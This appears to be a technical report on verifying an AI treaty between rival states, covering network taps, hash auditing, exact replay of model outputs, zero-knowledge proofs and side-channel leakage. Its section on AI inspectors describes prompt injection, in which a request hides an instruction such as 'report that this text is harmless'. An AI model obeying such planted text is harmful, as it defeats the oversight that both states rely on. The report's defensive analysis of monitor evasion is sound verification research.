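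Isolators are imperfect and work best for a particular color of light. Cankaya suggests additional protection for links where direction matters most. The sending end would have a laser but no light detector, and the receiving end a detector but no laser, whereas ordinary network equipment has both at each end. The Prover could also place splitters on both sides of the isolator and watch for light traveling in the blocked direction, which would be a sign of tampering or a fault. The link through which the Verifier requests particular records needs this protection most, because it leads into the auditing environment, where computers handle the Prover's secrets.

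### Random numbers that neither state controls

The warden needs a steady supply of random values. If the Prover supplied them, it could put its own messages in the headers, which the warden is supposed to prevent. If the Verifier supplied them from a device that can see the traffic, the device could write pieces of the Prover's secrets into the headers of packets bound for the internet, where the Verifier's intelligence agency could collect them.

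The two states can instead generate the values together with a coin-flip protocol. Here is how it would work with numbers of four binary digits:

1. The Prover's device picks 1011, and the Verifier's device picks 0110.
2. Each device sends the other a hash commitment to its number. As with any commitment to a short record, it includes a long random number to prevent guessing.
3. Once both commitments have arrived, the devices reveal their numbers and check them against the commitments.
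4. Both devices combine the numbers with XOR, an operation that gives 1 where two digits differ and 0 where they are the same.

| | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prover's number | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Verifier's number | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Result | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The result is random as long as at least one of the two numbers is. If the Verifier always picked 0110 and the Prover picked at random, each of the 16 possible results would still be equally likely. Without the commitments, the Prover could see 0110 before answering and choose the result. To get 0000, for example, it would answer with 0110.

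XOR also stops the Verifier's device from leaking secrets. Suppose it picked 0110 because those digits came from a model's weights. An agent on the internet would see only 1101 in the header and could not recover 0110 without the Prover's number. The Prover therefore has to keep its numbers inside the building and never use one twice.

Real port numbers have 16 binary digits, but the procedure is the same. The devices prepare long lists in advance, and the warden uses the values in order, so no packet has to wait for a coin flip. Both states watch the rewritten packets through splitters and confirm that each field contains the next value on the list, so neither has to trust the warden to pick the values honestly. A state that disliked a result could refuse to reveal its number, but the other state would notice.

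### Checking every hash

The Prover checks that the Verifier's processor sends out only hashes by recalculating each hash from its own copy of the traffic and comparing it with the one the processor sent. If the processor replaced some bits of a hash with bits from a secret file, each would have a one-in-two chance of matching the correct bit, so the chance that 20 of them would all match is about one in a million.

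The Prover checks each output while the device is in use, so delaying a trojan's activation gains an attacker little. This avoids much of the difficulty that defeated the designers of nuclear inspection devices, who had to worry about hidden switches that no test would reveal. The method works because hashing takes little computation and the Prover is allowed to see the data. In a warhead inspection, the host would also know what its own secret measurement contained, but the inspectors could not repeat the calculation without learning the secret.

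Even when the hashes are correct, the light that carries them can also carry hidden information. The Verifier's processor could slightly vary the timing, color or polarization of its light, and the Prover's receiver might not detect the changes. So the hashes first pass through a forwarding stage that the Prover controls. This stage converts the light into electrical signals, reads the bits, and resends them with its own laser at times it chooses, which removes anything else the original light carried.

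The forwarding stage could change the hashes. To let the Verifier detect this, another splitter after that stage returns a copy to the Verifier's processor, which compares it with the hashes it sent.

But a processor that finds a difference still has to send an alarm, and its normal route out of the building runs through the Prover's equipment. Cankaya lists a secure alarm channel among the unsolved problems. Signatures would help, because the Verifier could tell when someone had altered a signed hash or when an expected one had not arrived. But they would also bring back a version of the original problem, because the Prover cannot calculate the Verifier's signatures without the Verifier's secret key. Some signature methods allow many valid signatures for the same message, and the choice among them could hide data. The two states would need a method that allows only one valid signature per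 message.

The Verifier's processor could also leak a single bit by failing on purpose at a chosen moment, for instance by sending no hash. Recomputation reveals the failure but not whether it was deliberate. Cankaya suggests that the states should agree on how many faults to tolerate before investigating.

### What each state still has to trust

Each state has to trust its own processors, but no processor in this design needs the trust of both. The Verifier relies on its hash processor to record the traffic correctly, even though the processor is in the Prover's building. The Prover relies on the processor that recalculates the hashes and on its forwarding stage. Each state also relies on its own source of random numbers.

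| Part | What could go wrong | How a state can check |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier's hash processor | It sends secrets along with the hashes | The Prover recalculates each hash and forwards only the bits |
| Prover's forwarding stage | It changes or drops hashes | The Verifier's processor compares a copy of the output with what it sent |
| Random-number devices | One state steers the values | Both states commit to their numbers before revealing them |
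| Active warden | It writes hidden messages into headers | Both states compare the headers with the agreed values |
| Splitters and isolators | Someone has hidden electronics in them or changed where the light goes | Both states inspect them and take samples to a laboratory |

Both states have to trust the splitters, isolators and fibers. These are much easier to inspect than a chip, because an inspector only has to confirm that they contain glass and other simple optical materials and have no circuits that could process data. Both states must also believe that no other signal path leads out of the building.

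Cankaya proposes that each state distrust any chip it did not make and assemble at home. That seems right for such powerful opponents, but it limits which states could use the design. The United States and China each have a chip industry that could try to make a hash processor. A country that buys all its chips abroad would have to trust a supplier or ally. Even a large state would have to secure the tap's optical receiver.

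### How much traffic the Prover must keep

A data center with 200,000 accelerators that each generate 2,000 tokens a second, at about 200 bytes per token, would add to the Prover's records at a rate of

200,000 × 2,000 × 200 bytes = 80 gigabytes a second

Eighty gigabytes a second comes to about 6.9 petabytes a day, or roughly 2,500 petabytes a year. The storage appendix by Cankaya and colleagues uses the same assumptions for 100,000 accelerators and gets exactly half that rate, 40 gigabytes a second, or 1,260 petabytes a year. Cankaya's earlier estimate for 200,000 accelerators was 600 gigabits a second, close to the 640 gigabits a second here. It assumed about 1,500 tokens a second and 250 bytes per token, which differ from the assumptions here, but the differences nearly cancel out.

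Most of the volume is packaging, because the calculation assumes that each token travels in a message of its own. It also assumes that every accelerator answers requests at full speed all day and that the Prover does not compress anything. The result changes a great deal with other assumptions:

| What a data center with 200,000 accelerators sends | Petabytes a day |
|---|---|
| One token in each 200-byte message | 6.9 |
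| Ten tokens in each message of about 250 bytes | 0.9 |
| One token per message, but the Prover stores only a 3-byte number for each token | 0.1 |
| An average of 10 gigabits a second from each pod, whatever the traffic contains | 84 |

To store only the token numbers, the Prover would need to be able to rebuild every message exactly, including its labels and timestamps, because a single wrong character would change the hash. The last row uses the earlier example's round figure of 10 gigabits a second per pod, about 12 times what the chatbot answers alone would need. Nobody has published enough about the traffic of real AI data centers to say which row is closest.

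Cankaya and colleagues leave out users' requests, which they consider negligible. They assume that requests contain 20 times as many tokens as answers but come without the packaging, and conclude that answers still take up ten times as much space. But they count each token of a request as one byte, and a token of English text averages about four characters, so requests would add about 40% to the total instead of 10%. Images and long documents would add more.

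At the appendix's price of €500 for a 28-terabyte drive, storing a year of records for 200,000 accelerators would take 90,000 drives and cost €45 million, about half a percent of the cost of Colossus 1. But drives fail, and an auditor cannot tell a lost record from one that the Prover has withheld, so the Prover would want at least one spare copy, which would bring the cost to about 1%. If the records came to 84 petabytes a day instead, a single copy would cost about €550 million, well above the 1% that Cankaya hopes for. In that case, the states could agree to keep records for only a few months or to leave out some kinds of traffic.

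Hashing at this speed should not be difficult. According to Cankaya and colleagues, one hashing circuit on an older FPGA can process about 34 gigabits a second. Twelve such circuits would take up about 13% of a newer FPGA that costs around $4,000, and 19 would be enough for 640 gigabits a second.

The warden's table of connections may be harder to scale up. If each answer grows by one token every 30 milliseconds, 200,000 accelerators at full speed are working on about 12 million answers at once. Cankaya and colleagues point to an earlier warden that tracked 200,000 connections and expect this to be more than enough, which it would be if the gateway bundles many answers into each connection. Otherwise, the states could divide the table among smaller devices, perhaps one per pod, as the paper also suggests. A pod of 256 accelerators would handle only about 15,000 answers at once and send less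 than a gigabit a second.

Using one device per pod would also limit the damage when a device breaks. All of a pod's outside traffic has to pass through its device, so a failure cuts off only that pod. Cankaya estimates in a research note on network taps that a pod can earn about $100,000 a day, so operators would want backup equipment, which both states would also have to check.

### What engineers have built and tested

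Nobody has built a Secure Gateway Device. Cankaya and colleagues tested part of the idea in a software simulation, which processed about 39 megabits a second. One pod in the example above would send about 820 megabits a second, 21 times as much. The simulation was written in Python, a slow language for such work, so its speed is a poor guide to what dedicated hardware could do. According to the paper, Google has used ordinary servers that each processed 37 gigabits of internet traffic a second.

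Several of the parts already exist. Splitters are ordinary commercial products, and the German stock exchange uses 60 FPGA-based devices to copy and time-stamp its network traffic. Cankaya and colleagues cite NetWarden, a switch-based warden from Rice University, as evidence that wardens can handle links of 100 gigabits a second, which is more than enough for a pod's frontend traffic. But each of these systems has only one owner. The new part of the design is the cross-checking between two hostile owners, which has not been tested in hardware.

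Some of the components, including the fixed-circuit warden, do not exist yet either. Researchers have designed fast hashing circuits for FPGAs, but Cankaya knows of no commercial product that uses them to hash network traffic in this way.

According to Cankaya, the hardware engineering firm Amodo Design has compared ways to tap fast optical links, focusing on how much light they use up, how reliable they are and how much delay they add. The firm is still investigating whether passive splitters work under realistic conditions on links that send 53 to 112 billion light signals a second. Such links have little light to spare, and some use a type of fiber for which no suitable amplifier exists. Light loss matters mostly for taps on the backend and storage networks. It is less of a problem on the frontend, where the warden receives each packet and sends it out again with a fresh laser signal.

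Amodo says in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* that it is building a pilot system that combines network taps with recomputation on a rack of Nvidia H200 accelerators, and that it is also working on packet hashing and tap design. A successful pilot would show that the taps can record real AI traffic and that someone can check the records afterward, but not that the equipment can withstand attacks by a government.

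Cankaya and colleagues think a demonstration of the Secure Gateway Device would need only one server that runs a model, one FPGA-based device and one server that checks the records. They expect the main cost to be a few months' salaries for a small team of engineers, with the parts costing much less. They argue that a larger system would mostly need more of the same hardware. That is plausible for speed and storage, but each additional device gives an attacker another target, and they acknowledge that guarding the equipment becomes the main difficulty at full scale. They also want specialists to attack the design before anyone relies on it.

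### What could still get out

The device is meant to stop the results of hidden work from leaving the data center. It does not directly prevent the work, and it does little to restrict what comes in. A user's request can contain any text, so the Prover could easily disguise instructions to its own machines as ordinary requests. Cankaya and colleagues consider having a warden reword incoming requests, but rewording could make the model's answers worse, and they leave the idea for later research.

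The Prover could also signal by faking hardware failures. Judging by failures during the training of Meta's Llama 3 model, a data center with 200,000 accelerators would have about 96 unexpected hardware failures a day. If each one interrupts an answer of up to 8,000 tokens, the point of interruption can convey about 13 bits, which adds up to roughly 1,200 bits a day. To send more, the Prover would have to fake more failures than normal, which auditors could look for in the records. Outgoing maintenance data, such as fan speeds and temperatures, could also carry hidden messages, because nobody can recalculate a temperature to check it. The states would have to agree on how much of this data may leave the data center.

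The largest remaining gap is that the Prover can hide data in outputs that auditors cannot reproduce exactly, at up to about 40 megabits a second in the paper's worst case. At that rate, a one-terabyte model could be smuggled out in 2.3 days. The worst case assumes that all 200,000 accelerators answer requests at full speed and that the Prover controls every answer, so a real Prover would probably manage less. But even a thousandth of the worst-case rate would be 400 times the 100 bits a second that Cankaya's research note gives for frontend taps. The note's figure is realistic only if the states can close this gap.

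Exact replay would close this gap, because an auditor who could reproduce every answer to the last bit would notice any change. The Prover would have to record the details that affect its results, such as the hardware, the software versions and how many requests the accelerators processed together. Cankaya and colleagues find it encouraging that the Chinese company DeepSeek has published software that makes a large commercial model's results repeatable, apparently with little loss of speed.

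They also suggest that the warden could add a little noise to the model's choice of each token, just enough to mask the small differences that hardware causes. The server would send the warden about 50 candidate tokens with their scores, and the warden would return one. They estimate that this would take only microseconds per token and about 400 kilobytes a second for each accelerator. For 200,000 accelerators, that adds up to 80 gigabytes a second, as much as all the outgoing answers. The warden would also have to take part in writing every answer, which would undercut the main argument for trusting it, that it handles only headers and timing. Exact replay keeps the device simple and moves the difficult work to the auditing environment.

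## How recorded workloads are checked without handing them over

Network taps give the Verifier a growing list of hashes, but the hashes alone do not show whether the Prover followed the rules. The main designs therefore take a sample of the hashes and send the original traffic they were computed from into an auditing environment, which reruns the declared work and releases only an agreed verdict.

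### One audit from start to finish

Suppose the sample includes a chatbot's translation of a user's sentence. Under the design in Cankaya's working paper, the audit would go like this:

1. The Verifier picks hashes at random and sends its choice into the auditing environment through a one-way link.
2. The Prover supplies the matching traffic, the index entries that describe it (for example, "answer to request 4127, model A"), and a log of the conditions under which its accelerators ran the model.
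3. Each party's computers hash the traffic and compare the results with the Verifier's hashes. They then reassemble the packets into a request and an answer, and check that the index describes them correctly.
4. They rerun model A on the request under the logged conditions and compare the result with the recorded answer.
5. They check whether the rules allow this work, for instance whether model A is on the approved list.
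6. They compare verdicts. If the verdicts differ, nothing leaves the environment.
7. If the verdicts match, the result goes out through equipment that the Prover controls, and both states receive a copy.

After a clean audit, the output could be just the hashes the Verifier asked about. After a failed audit, it could be the hashes of the suspicious records, so the Verifier would know which records to ask about without having read them.

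Since one hash may cover only part of the translation, the Verifier would ask for several consecutive hashes, enough to include whole files.

Cankaya recommends at least three sets of computers, one trusted by the Prover, one by the Verifier and one by a third party. The sets should have different hardware, software and suppliers, because an attacker who found a flaw common to all three could falsify every verdict. TrustGuard, a prototype that Cankaya cites, is a simpler device built on a similar principle. It places a small circuit between a processor and the outside world, and the circuit repeats the processor's arithmetic before letting any result out. The circuit's design is only 3,543 lines of code, short enough for experts to check thoroughly. But TrustGuard depends on its users trusting the circuit, and rival states would have no circuit that they both trusted.

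### Rerunning the work on an untrusted machine

A computer simple enough for a state to trust fully would be far too slow to run a large model. Each party would therefore pair a small trusted computer, which Cankaya calls the instructor, with a fast machine called the executor. The executor could be an ordinary AI accelerator. The instructor gives the executor the model's weights, the recorded inputs and the logged conditions, but not the Prover's claimed result. The executor returns its own result, and the instructor compares it with the claimed one.

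Suppose the Prover ran an unapproved model and recorded the work as model A's. To hide this, a tampered executor would have to return the Prover's recorded result, which it has not received. If it runs model A as instructed, its result differs from the recorded one, and the instructor detects the mismatch. China could therefore rerun American work on Nvidia accelerators without having to trust Nvidia.

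The instructor has to choose carefully what to withhold from the accelerator. An accelerator can process a finished answer several times faster than it can generate one, because it can work on all the tokens at once. But if it receives the whole answer, it already has the tokens that the Prover claims. The instructor can instead withhold some of the model's intermediate calculations, provided the Prover committed to a hash of them when the workload originally ran.

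The Prover might also try to hide the expected result in the data it supplies, for example in a long list of log entries that a tampered executor could decode. A strict log format would make this harder. Three parties also run separate executors, so the attacker would have to tamper with all of them.

### Inside the Prover's site or in a neutral building

Cankaya would put the auditing environment inside the Prover's data center, so that no confidential data leaves the building, even encrypted. But every monitored data center would then need its own environment, and each one is another place where secrets could leak. The Verifier's computers would also sit in a building that its rival owns.

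Harack and colleagues would instead have the states jointly build, maintain and guard their mutually verified data center on neutral ground. One such center could serve many sites, and neither state would control the building. But the Prover would have to send encrypted copies of its records there, and a single break-in could expose the secrets of every member state. For military work, a Prover would probably insist on an environment in its own territory.

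The neutral center is part of a scheme for what Harack and colleagues call verifiable confidential computing. In the ideal version, a state would prove that all its computations followed the rules while keeping its data completely private. Harack and colleagues describe two ways to come close to this, which differ in how the Prover's data center produces its hash commitments.

| | Commitments from AI chips | Commitments from the network |
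|---|---|---|
| How it works | Confidential computing features in the chips commit to the code and data they use | New devices on the network commit to all traffic |
| What the states have to accept | The chipmaker's keys, and the chip's resistance to attack | Close inspection of the devices, and of the enclosures that keep traffic from going around them |
| How ready it is | Some leading chips already have the features | Someone still has to design and build the devices, at an unknown cost |

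Both versions need the neutral center, continuous monitoring of the hardware and very strong security. The chip version could start sooner, but Nvidia did not intend the confidential computing in its Hopper chips to withstand sophisticated physical attacks. Harack and colleagues suggest using both versions together, because an attacker who steals a chipmaker's keys would still have to get past the network devices.

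The neutral center would also need computers that both states trust, which brings back the problem of verifying a chip. The states could probably solve this as Cankaya does, by each bringing their own computers and comparing the results.

Harack and colleagues also describe a way to stop a cheater from benefiting from a forbidden training run. When a run ends, the data center would encrypt the new model with two keys, one from each state, and send a copy to the neutral center. Once the model passed its checks, the Verifier would hand over its key and the Prover could use the model. A Prover that trained a forbidden model could not open it, so even a late audit would deter cheating. However, the Verifier could refuse to release its key during a political dispute, locking an honest Prover out of a very expensive model. The method also depends on hardware that forces the encryption, such as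 confidential computing or a device like FlexHEG.

### Why the same request can give different answers

An audit by replay works only if the auditor can tell an honest result from a false one. This is difficult because a model can give different answers to the same request even when nobody has changed anything.

The main cause is rounding, which can make a total depend on the order of addition. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits of every result and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it gets 100.4 and rounds to 100. Adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it starts with 0.4 + 0.4, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

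An accelerator keeps more digits than that, but it adds up long lists of numbers in many parallel pieces. The order of the additions, and therefore the rounding, depends on the chip, the software and the batch size (the number of requests processed together). A tiny difference in rounding can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ too. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a large Qwen model received the same request 1,000 times and gave 80 different answers, although the software always picked the highest-scoring token.

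### Reproducing every bit

These differences are usually predictable, as Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found by repeating runs on rented Nvidia accelerators. When the conditions were the same, the results matched to the last bit, even on different copies of the same chip from different cloud companies. To make this possible, the Prover has to log five things:

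- the accelerator model;
- the exact weights, in the number format used;
- how the work was divided among accelerators;
- the versions of all the software;
- the batch size at each step.

Only the batch size changes from moment to moment, and logging it takes one extra number per step. The contents of the other requests in the batch made no difference in these tests.

The exceptions were routines in which parallel pieces add to a shared total in whatever order they finish. That order changes from run to run, so it can't be reproduced from a log. Cankaya found the problem only in certain routines for models with compressed weights. In one case, turning on a different routine fixed it.

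Others are less confident that a short log is enough. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) lists much more to record, including the order of requests, the state of the random-number generator and whether the software reused saved results from earlier requests. It warns that even a full log does not guarantee identical results, though it makes differences easier to explain. In *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), only 16 of 20 repeated runs matched token for token with the same model and input. A treaty would have to prescribe software known to produce repeatable results, and that software would need long testing before anyone treated a mismatch as evidence of cheating.

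An auditor does not necessarily need the same kind of chip as the Prover. Cankaya wrote an emulator, a program for ordinary processors that imitates each rounding step of an Nvidia accelerator, and tested it on Qwen3-4B, a small open model with 4 billion weights. The emulator exactly matched the results of four kinds of accelerator in one of the model's two main building blocks, and it matched all 71 million numbers compared in the other, more complicated block. It also reproduced a complete pass through the model's 36 layers. It failed mainly on short texts on the H100, where Nvidia's software sometimes used a proprietary routine that the emulator could not imitate. At 100 tokens, 38% of the numbers in one step were wrong, but the problem did not occur at 250 tokens.

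The amount of computation needed looks manageable. Cankaya considers a daily audit of 3,200 requests, each about 6,000 tokens long, to a model that uses 100 billion weights per token. The audit would take about 4 × 10^18 operations, which three server processors could do in a day if emulation were perfectly efficient. Cankaya expects it to need at least ten times as many processors, or about 30 or more.

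However, the 3,200 requests in this estimate come from 50 batches of 64. If the Prover falsifies whole batches, the Verifier has made only 50 independent checks, and its chance of catching a 0.1% violation falls from 96% to about 5%. The Verifier would do better to check one request from each of 3,200 batches. This should add little work for the emulator, since the contents of the other requests in the batch do not affect the result.

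Exact replay can sometimes expose hidden work as well as false answers. If the Prover declares a batch of 64 requests but secretly adds a 65th, the rounding in the declared answers may change. But in Cankaya's tests, some neighboring batch sizes gave identical results, and batch size made no difference when the model was reading a prompt of more than about 4,000 tokens. The average prompt in the usage data Cankaya cites is about 5,400 tokens, so a secret request could often go unnoticed while the model is reading prompts.

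Some newer software, such as DeepSeek's, is designed to give the same result regardless of batch size. That makes replay simpler but removes this clue. States would have to decide which they valued more.

Cankaya tested only inference and only Nvidia chips. The emulator does not yet handle mixture-of-experts models, which use a different part of their weights for each token and include most of the leading models. Several such models did give repeatable results on real accelerators. Training is harder to reproduce because it uses more routines in which the order of addition can vary. *ReplayAudit* (2026) nonetheless reproduced all 2,100 training steps it tested, on models with 7 to 14 billion weights. The software that made training repeatable also made it roughly 9% to 13% slower. The runs were short and adjusted existing models, so they do not show that replay would work for a frontier training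 run on tens of thousands of accelerators.

### Allowing for small differences

If exact replay is impossible, an auditor can test whether the differences between the replay and the record are too large for rounding to explain. Karvonen and colleagues developed a method for this called Token-DiFR, mainly so that customers could check whether a company was running the model it advertised.

A language model gives each possible next token a score. The software adds a random number to each score and picks the token with the highest total. Suppose "house" has a score of 2.0 and "home" has 1.9, and the random numbers are 0.3 and 0.5. The totals are 2.3 and 2.4, so the software picks "home". An auditor who knows the seed, the starting value that determines the random numbers, can repeat the calculation and measure the gap between the highest total and the recorded token's total. If the recorded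 token is "home", the gap is zero. If it is "house", the gap is 0.1, which might be due to rounding. But if it is a word with a total of −3, the gap is 5.4, and something is clearly wrong. The auditor averages the gaps over many tokens.

Karvonen and colleagues tested three models with between 8 and 30 billion weights, using about a million tokens for each of nine setups per model. More than 98% of the tokens matched exactly when the setup was honest. They then tested changes such as compressing the weights to 4 bits each, which a Prover might do in secret to free memory and computation for hidden work. Token-DiFR detected this compression almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Subtler changes took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect.

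The method worked less well on the largest model when the honest runs came from a mixture of chips. In that case, it could not reliably detect a small increase in the randomness of the model's output, but it could when the auditor used the same chips and software as the operator.

A companion method, Activation-DiFR, compares short fingerprints of the model's intermediate numbers. It detected 4-bit weights from only two tokens. But it does not show that the model generated the recorded text, because a Prover could write any text, run it through the approved model and record the matching fingerprints.

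These methods work with today's software, so they would be useful for a first agreement, before exact replay is ready. They suit a treaty less well in the long run, because the Prover can hide a message in any difference the auditor tolerates. They could also miss extra work in a batch. When Cankaya compared runs on two generations of Nvidia chips without emulation, the differences between the chips obscured the effect of changing the batch size.

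### What 3,000 checks can establish

If 1 record in 1,000 is false, 3,000 perfect checks of randomly chosen records have about a 95% chance of finding at least one false record. This follows from the sampling formula in the first section and holds for a data center of any size.

But 0.1% of 200,000 accelerators is 200 accelerators. If each generated 2,000 tokens a second, a cheater could use them to produce 35 billion tokens a day for a forbidden purpose such as fraud. They would be not much use for training a large model, because they would need about four years to perform 10^25 operations. To get the same 95% chance of catching a violation that uses only 20 accelerators, the Verifier would need about 30,000 checks.

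Real checks also raise false alarms. If an honest record fails 0.1% of the time, an honest Prover can expect three alarms in 3,000 checks. A Prover that falsified 0.1% of its records could expect about six. Both counts vary by chance, so the two Provers are hard to tell apart. If the Verifier makes an accusation only after seven or more alarms, it accuses an honest Prover in about 3% of audits and catches the cheater in only 39%. With daily audits, an honest Prover would be falsely accused about once a month.

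More checks make the difference clearer. With 30,000 checks, the honest Prover can expect 30 alarms and the cheater 60. A threshold of 45 alarms would catch the cheater 98% of the time and wrongly flag an honest Prover in fewer than 1% of audits. A lower false-alarm rate would help even more. DiFR's tests allowed a 1% rate, which would produce 30 false alarms in 3,000 checks and make a 0.1% violation very hard to notice. The best argument for exact replay is that honest records should almost never fail it.

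### Telling a fault from a violation

States could investigate each alarm instead of relying only on the number of alarms. Cankaya warns that the agreement will soon collapse if the Verifier treats every mismatch as cheating, but that the Prover can pass off cheating as broken equipment if the Verifier accepts every excuse. Cankaya wants the states to test the system in advance to learn which faults are common, and to agree on a procedure that reveals more information at each step until they know the cause of the mismatch.

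Negotiators would have to write that procedure, but some of the early steps are fairly obvious:

| What the audit finds | Possible fault | Possible violation | A sensible next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| The data is missing or does not match its hash | A storage drive failed | The Prover withheld or changed a record | Ask for the spare copy |
| The rerun gives a different result | An accelerator made an error, or the log is wrong | The Prover ran a different model or did hidden work | Rerun on the same kind of chip, then check more records from that pod |
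| The parties' computers disagree | One computer is broken or badly set up | A state tampered with its own computer | Replace the computer that disagrees and repeat the check |

Repeating the check should rule out most faults in the auditing equipment. It will not help if the Prover's accelerator made the error when it first ran the workload, because the bad result is already in the record. In that case, the auditor can check a few hundred more records from the same pod. A stray error caused by radiation affects one record, but a hidden workload that ran for days should leave many false records in the pod, and the extra checks would probably find another one.

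A faulty accelerator could also produce many errors in one place. If the errors stop when technicians replace it, the Prover's explanation becomes more believable, though a cheater could stop its hidden work at the same moment. Inspectors could test the removed accelerator in a laboratory to see whether it repeats the errors.

Harack and colleagues suggest that people might step in only in the rare cases when the automatic checks give an unclear answer. This would protect the Prover's secrets most of the time, but an honest Prover may eventually have to choose between showing a confidential record to a human inspector and remaining under suspicion.

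### Forbidden uses and AI inspectors

Replay can show that an approved model produced an answer, but not whether the answer broke a rule. Checking a model against an approved list is simple because its weights either match or don't. Judging a request's purpose is harder, and there would be too many requests for people to read.

AI inspectors could do most of this reading. Cankaya cites a protocol called Agentic Witnessing, in which a language model examines private files and can return only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". The protocol uses confidential computing to protect the files, but the inspector could run in an auditing environment instead. AI companies already do something similar with their own customers' data. Anthropic's Clio system looks for patterns of misuse in conversations with its Claude models and shows staff only general summaries. Anthropic deliberately keeps it from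 triggering penalties automatically.

Mistakes would be a serious problem because forbidden uses may be rare. In the earlier example, a campaign made a million forbidden requests on a day when the data center answered 17 billion, and the Verifier checked 11,000 of them. On average, a sample of that size contains 0.65 forbidden requests. If the inspector recognizes every forbidden request but wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent ones, it will raise about 11 false alarms, and about 1 alarm in 18 will be real. Repeating the check, which helps with hardware faults, would not help here because the same inspector would probably make the same mistake about the same text.

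The Prover can also try to fool the inspector. A request might contain a hidden instruction such as "report that this text is harmless" (prompt injection). If all the parties use the same inspector, their verdicts will match, but the Prover can practice against its own copy until it finds wording that passes. Using different inspectors makes this harder, but more verdicts will be delayed because the inspectors will sometimes disagree even when the Prover hasn't cheated. Harack and colleagues suggest that states keep parts of their tests secret so that others cannot prepare for them. The Prover would then have to let secret software examine its data, and would want strict limits on what that software could report.

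Cankaya lists the reliability of AI inspectors under attack as an open question. Even a moderate chance of detection may deter a cautious state, so the inspectors do not have to be perfect. But for now, their verdicts would be better used to choose which records to examine more closely than to prove that a state broke the agreement.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

Cryptography might eventually remove the need for an auditing environment. A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing the underlying data. Under an AI treaty, the Prover might prove that it knows a request, an answer and a set of weights that match given hashes, and that running the model with those weights on that request gives that answer. The Prover would compute the proof on its own machines and send it to the Verifier, which could check it in seconds without any of its devices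 handling the Prover's data.

The problem has been the amount of computation needed to produce the proofs. ZKML, an early system that Cankaya describes, took about an hour on 128 processor cores for a model with only 81 million weights. In 2024, zkLLM needed 803 seconds on one A100 accelerator to prove a single pass of 2,048 tokens through a model with 13 billion weights. That is still slow, but the Prover has to prove only a sample of requests. Cankaya calculates that 100 accelerators could produce about 11,000 such proofs a day. If none failed, the Verifier could be 95% confident that fewer than 0.028% of requests broke the rules. Those 100 accelerators would be 0.05% of the total in a data center with 200,000.

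Newer systems are much faster. *Sable* (2026) compares their proving time per weight per token. zkLLM took 30.2 picoseconds (trillionths of a second), while Sable takes 0.48 to 0.75 on a model with 32 billion weights. Part of the improvement comes from a better chip. Sable's proofs are also not yet zero-knowledge, so they do not guarantee that the Prover's data stays secret. The fastest zero-knowledge system, FlashProve, took 0.56 picoseconds on an H100 with a mixture-of-experts model, counting only the weights that each token uses. At that rate, zkLLM's 803-second proof would take about 15 seconds.

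It would then take about 12 H100s to prove 3,000 requests a day, each 6,000 tokens long, for a model that uses 100 billion weights per token. The real number would be higher, because FlashProve's figure comes from texts of 1,024 tokens and some of the work grows faster than the length of the text. Published speeds may also be hard to match. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) reran a public version of zkLLM on a somewhat different setup, and the run took about 1.9 times as long as zkLLM's developers had reported.

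Much larger models remain difficult for some methods. *Seal, Then Sample* saved work by proving only 5 of the 163 parts of a computation, but it still needed almost 14 hours for one run of a model with 70 billion weights. Most of that time went into redoing the model's calculation with whole numbers. If only one part were false, a random selection of 5 would have a 3% chance of including it.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) presents a method that takes milliseconds, but the method reveals some of the model's weights and intermediate numbers and relies on weaker assumptions. A company and its customers might accept this, but rival states are unlikely to.

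Proofs about training have also begun to appear. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports that proving a 512-token sample took 16 seconds for the smallest model and 131 seconds for one 104 times larger. A frontier training run processes trillions of tokens, so the Verifier would again have to rely on a small random sample.

Even fast proofs would not yet replace replay completely. They work with whole numbers, while accelerators round during the calculation, so the proof's answer may not exactly match the recorded one. The Prover could in theory prove every rounding step that Cankaya's emulator imitates, but nobody knows how much slower that would be. Most proof systems also require the Prover to reveal the model's architecture, such as its number of layers, which companies often keep secret. Researchers have found a way to hide the architecture for an older kind of image-recognition model.

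The proofs would also not solve the problem of judgment. The Prover could prove that an agreed AI inspector had read a secret answer and found nothing wrong with it, but that finding would be only as reliable as the inspector. Cankaya therefore treats the auditing environment as the plan for now and zero-knowledge proofs as a backup to adopt if they become practical.

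## What a rival state could learn about sensitive workloads

Even a perfect audit gives the Verifier some information, because a steady stream of hashes and verdicts can show when a data center is busy. If someone subverts the equipment, the Verifier could learn much more. Before agreeing to audits, the Prover will want to know which secrets could leak and how fast.

### What the Prover has to lose

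Model weights are the most valuable files in many AI data centers. A rival that copied them would get the result of an expensive training run almost for free. The rival could remove the model's safeguards, train it further for its own purposes, or search it for weaknesses to use against anyone who relied on it.

Training methods take up much less space. A trick that halves the cost of training might fit on two pages, and a rival that learned it could get more training out of its own chips. The Prover might never discover the theft, because the rival could have found the same trick by itself.

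If customers' data leaked, the Prover's companies would lose trust and business. The data would also be useful to spies, since engineers may paste unreleased designs into a chatbot and officials may ask it about plans they have not announced.

Leaks about military and intelligence work could be the most damaging. A few requests might reveal which targets analysts are studying or which of the rival's computers they have broken into. The rival could then move the targets or secure the computers. Even learning that a pod has started doing military work could warn the rival of an operation.

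A leak far too slow to steal a model could still do serious harm. A one-terabyte model contains 8 trillion bits and two pages of text contain about 48,000, but one bit is enough to reveal whether a pod is doing military work.

### What leaks when everything works

In the Secure Gateway Device that Cankaya and colleagues propose, each hash covers an agreed number of packets, so more traffic produces more hashes. If that number is 150 and each packet carries one token, a pod that generates 512,000 tokens a second produces about 3,400 hashes a second. The hash rate falls at night, when fewer people use the model. Filler packets would blur this pattern, but the hash rate could still rise with the number of open connections. A rival that counted the hashes might notice that a pod used by the military had become unusually busy.

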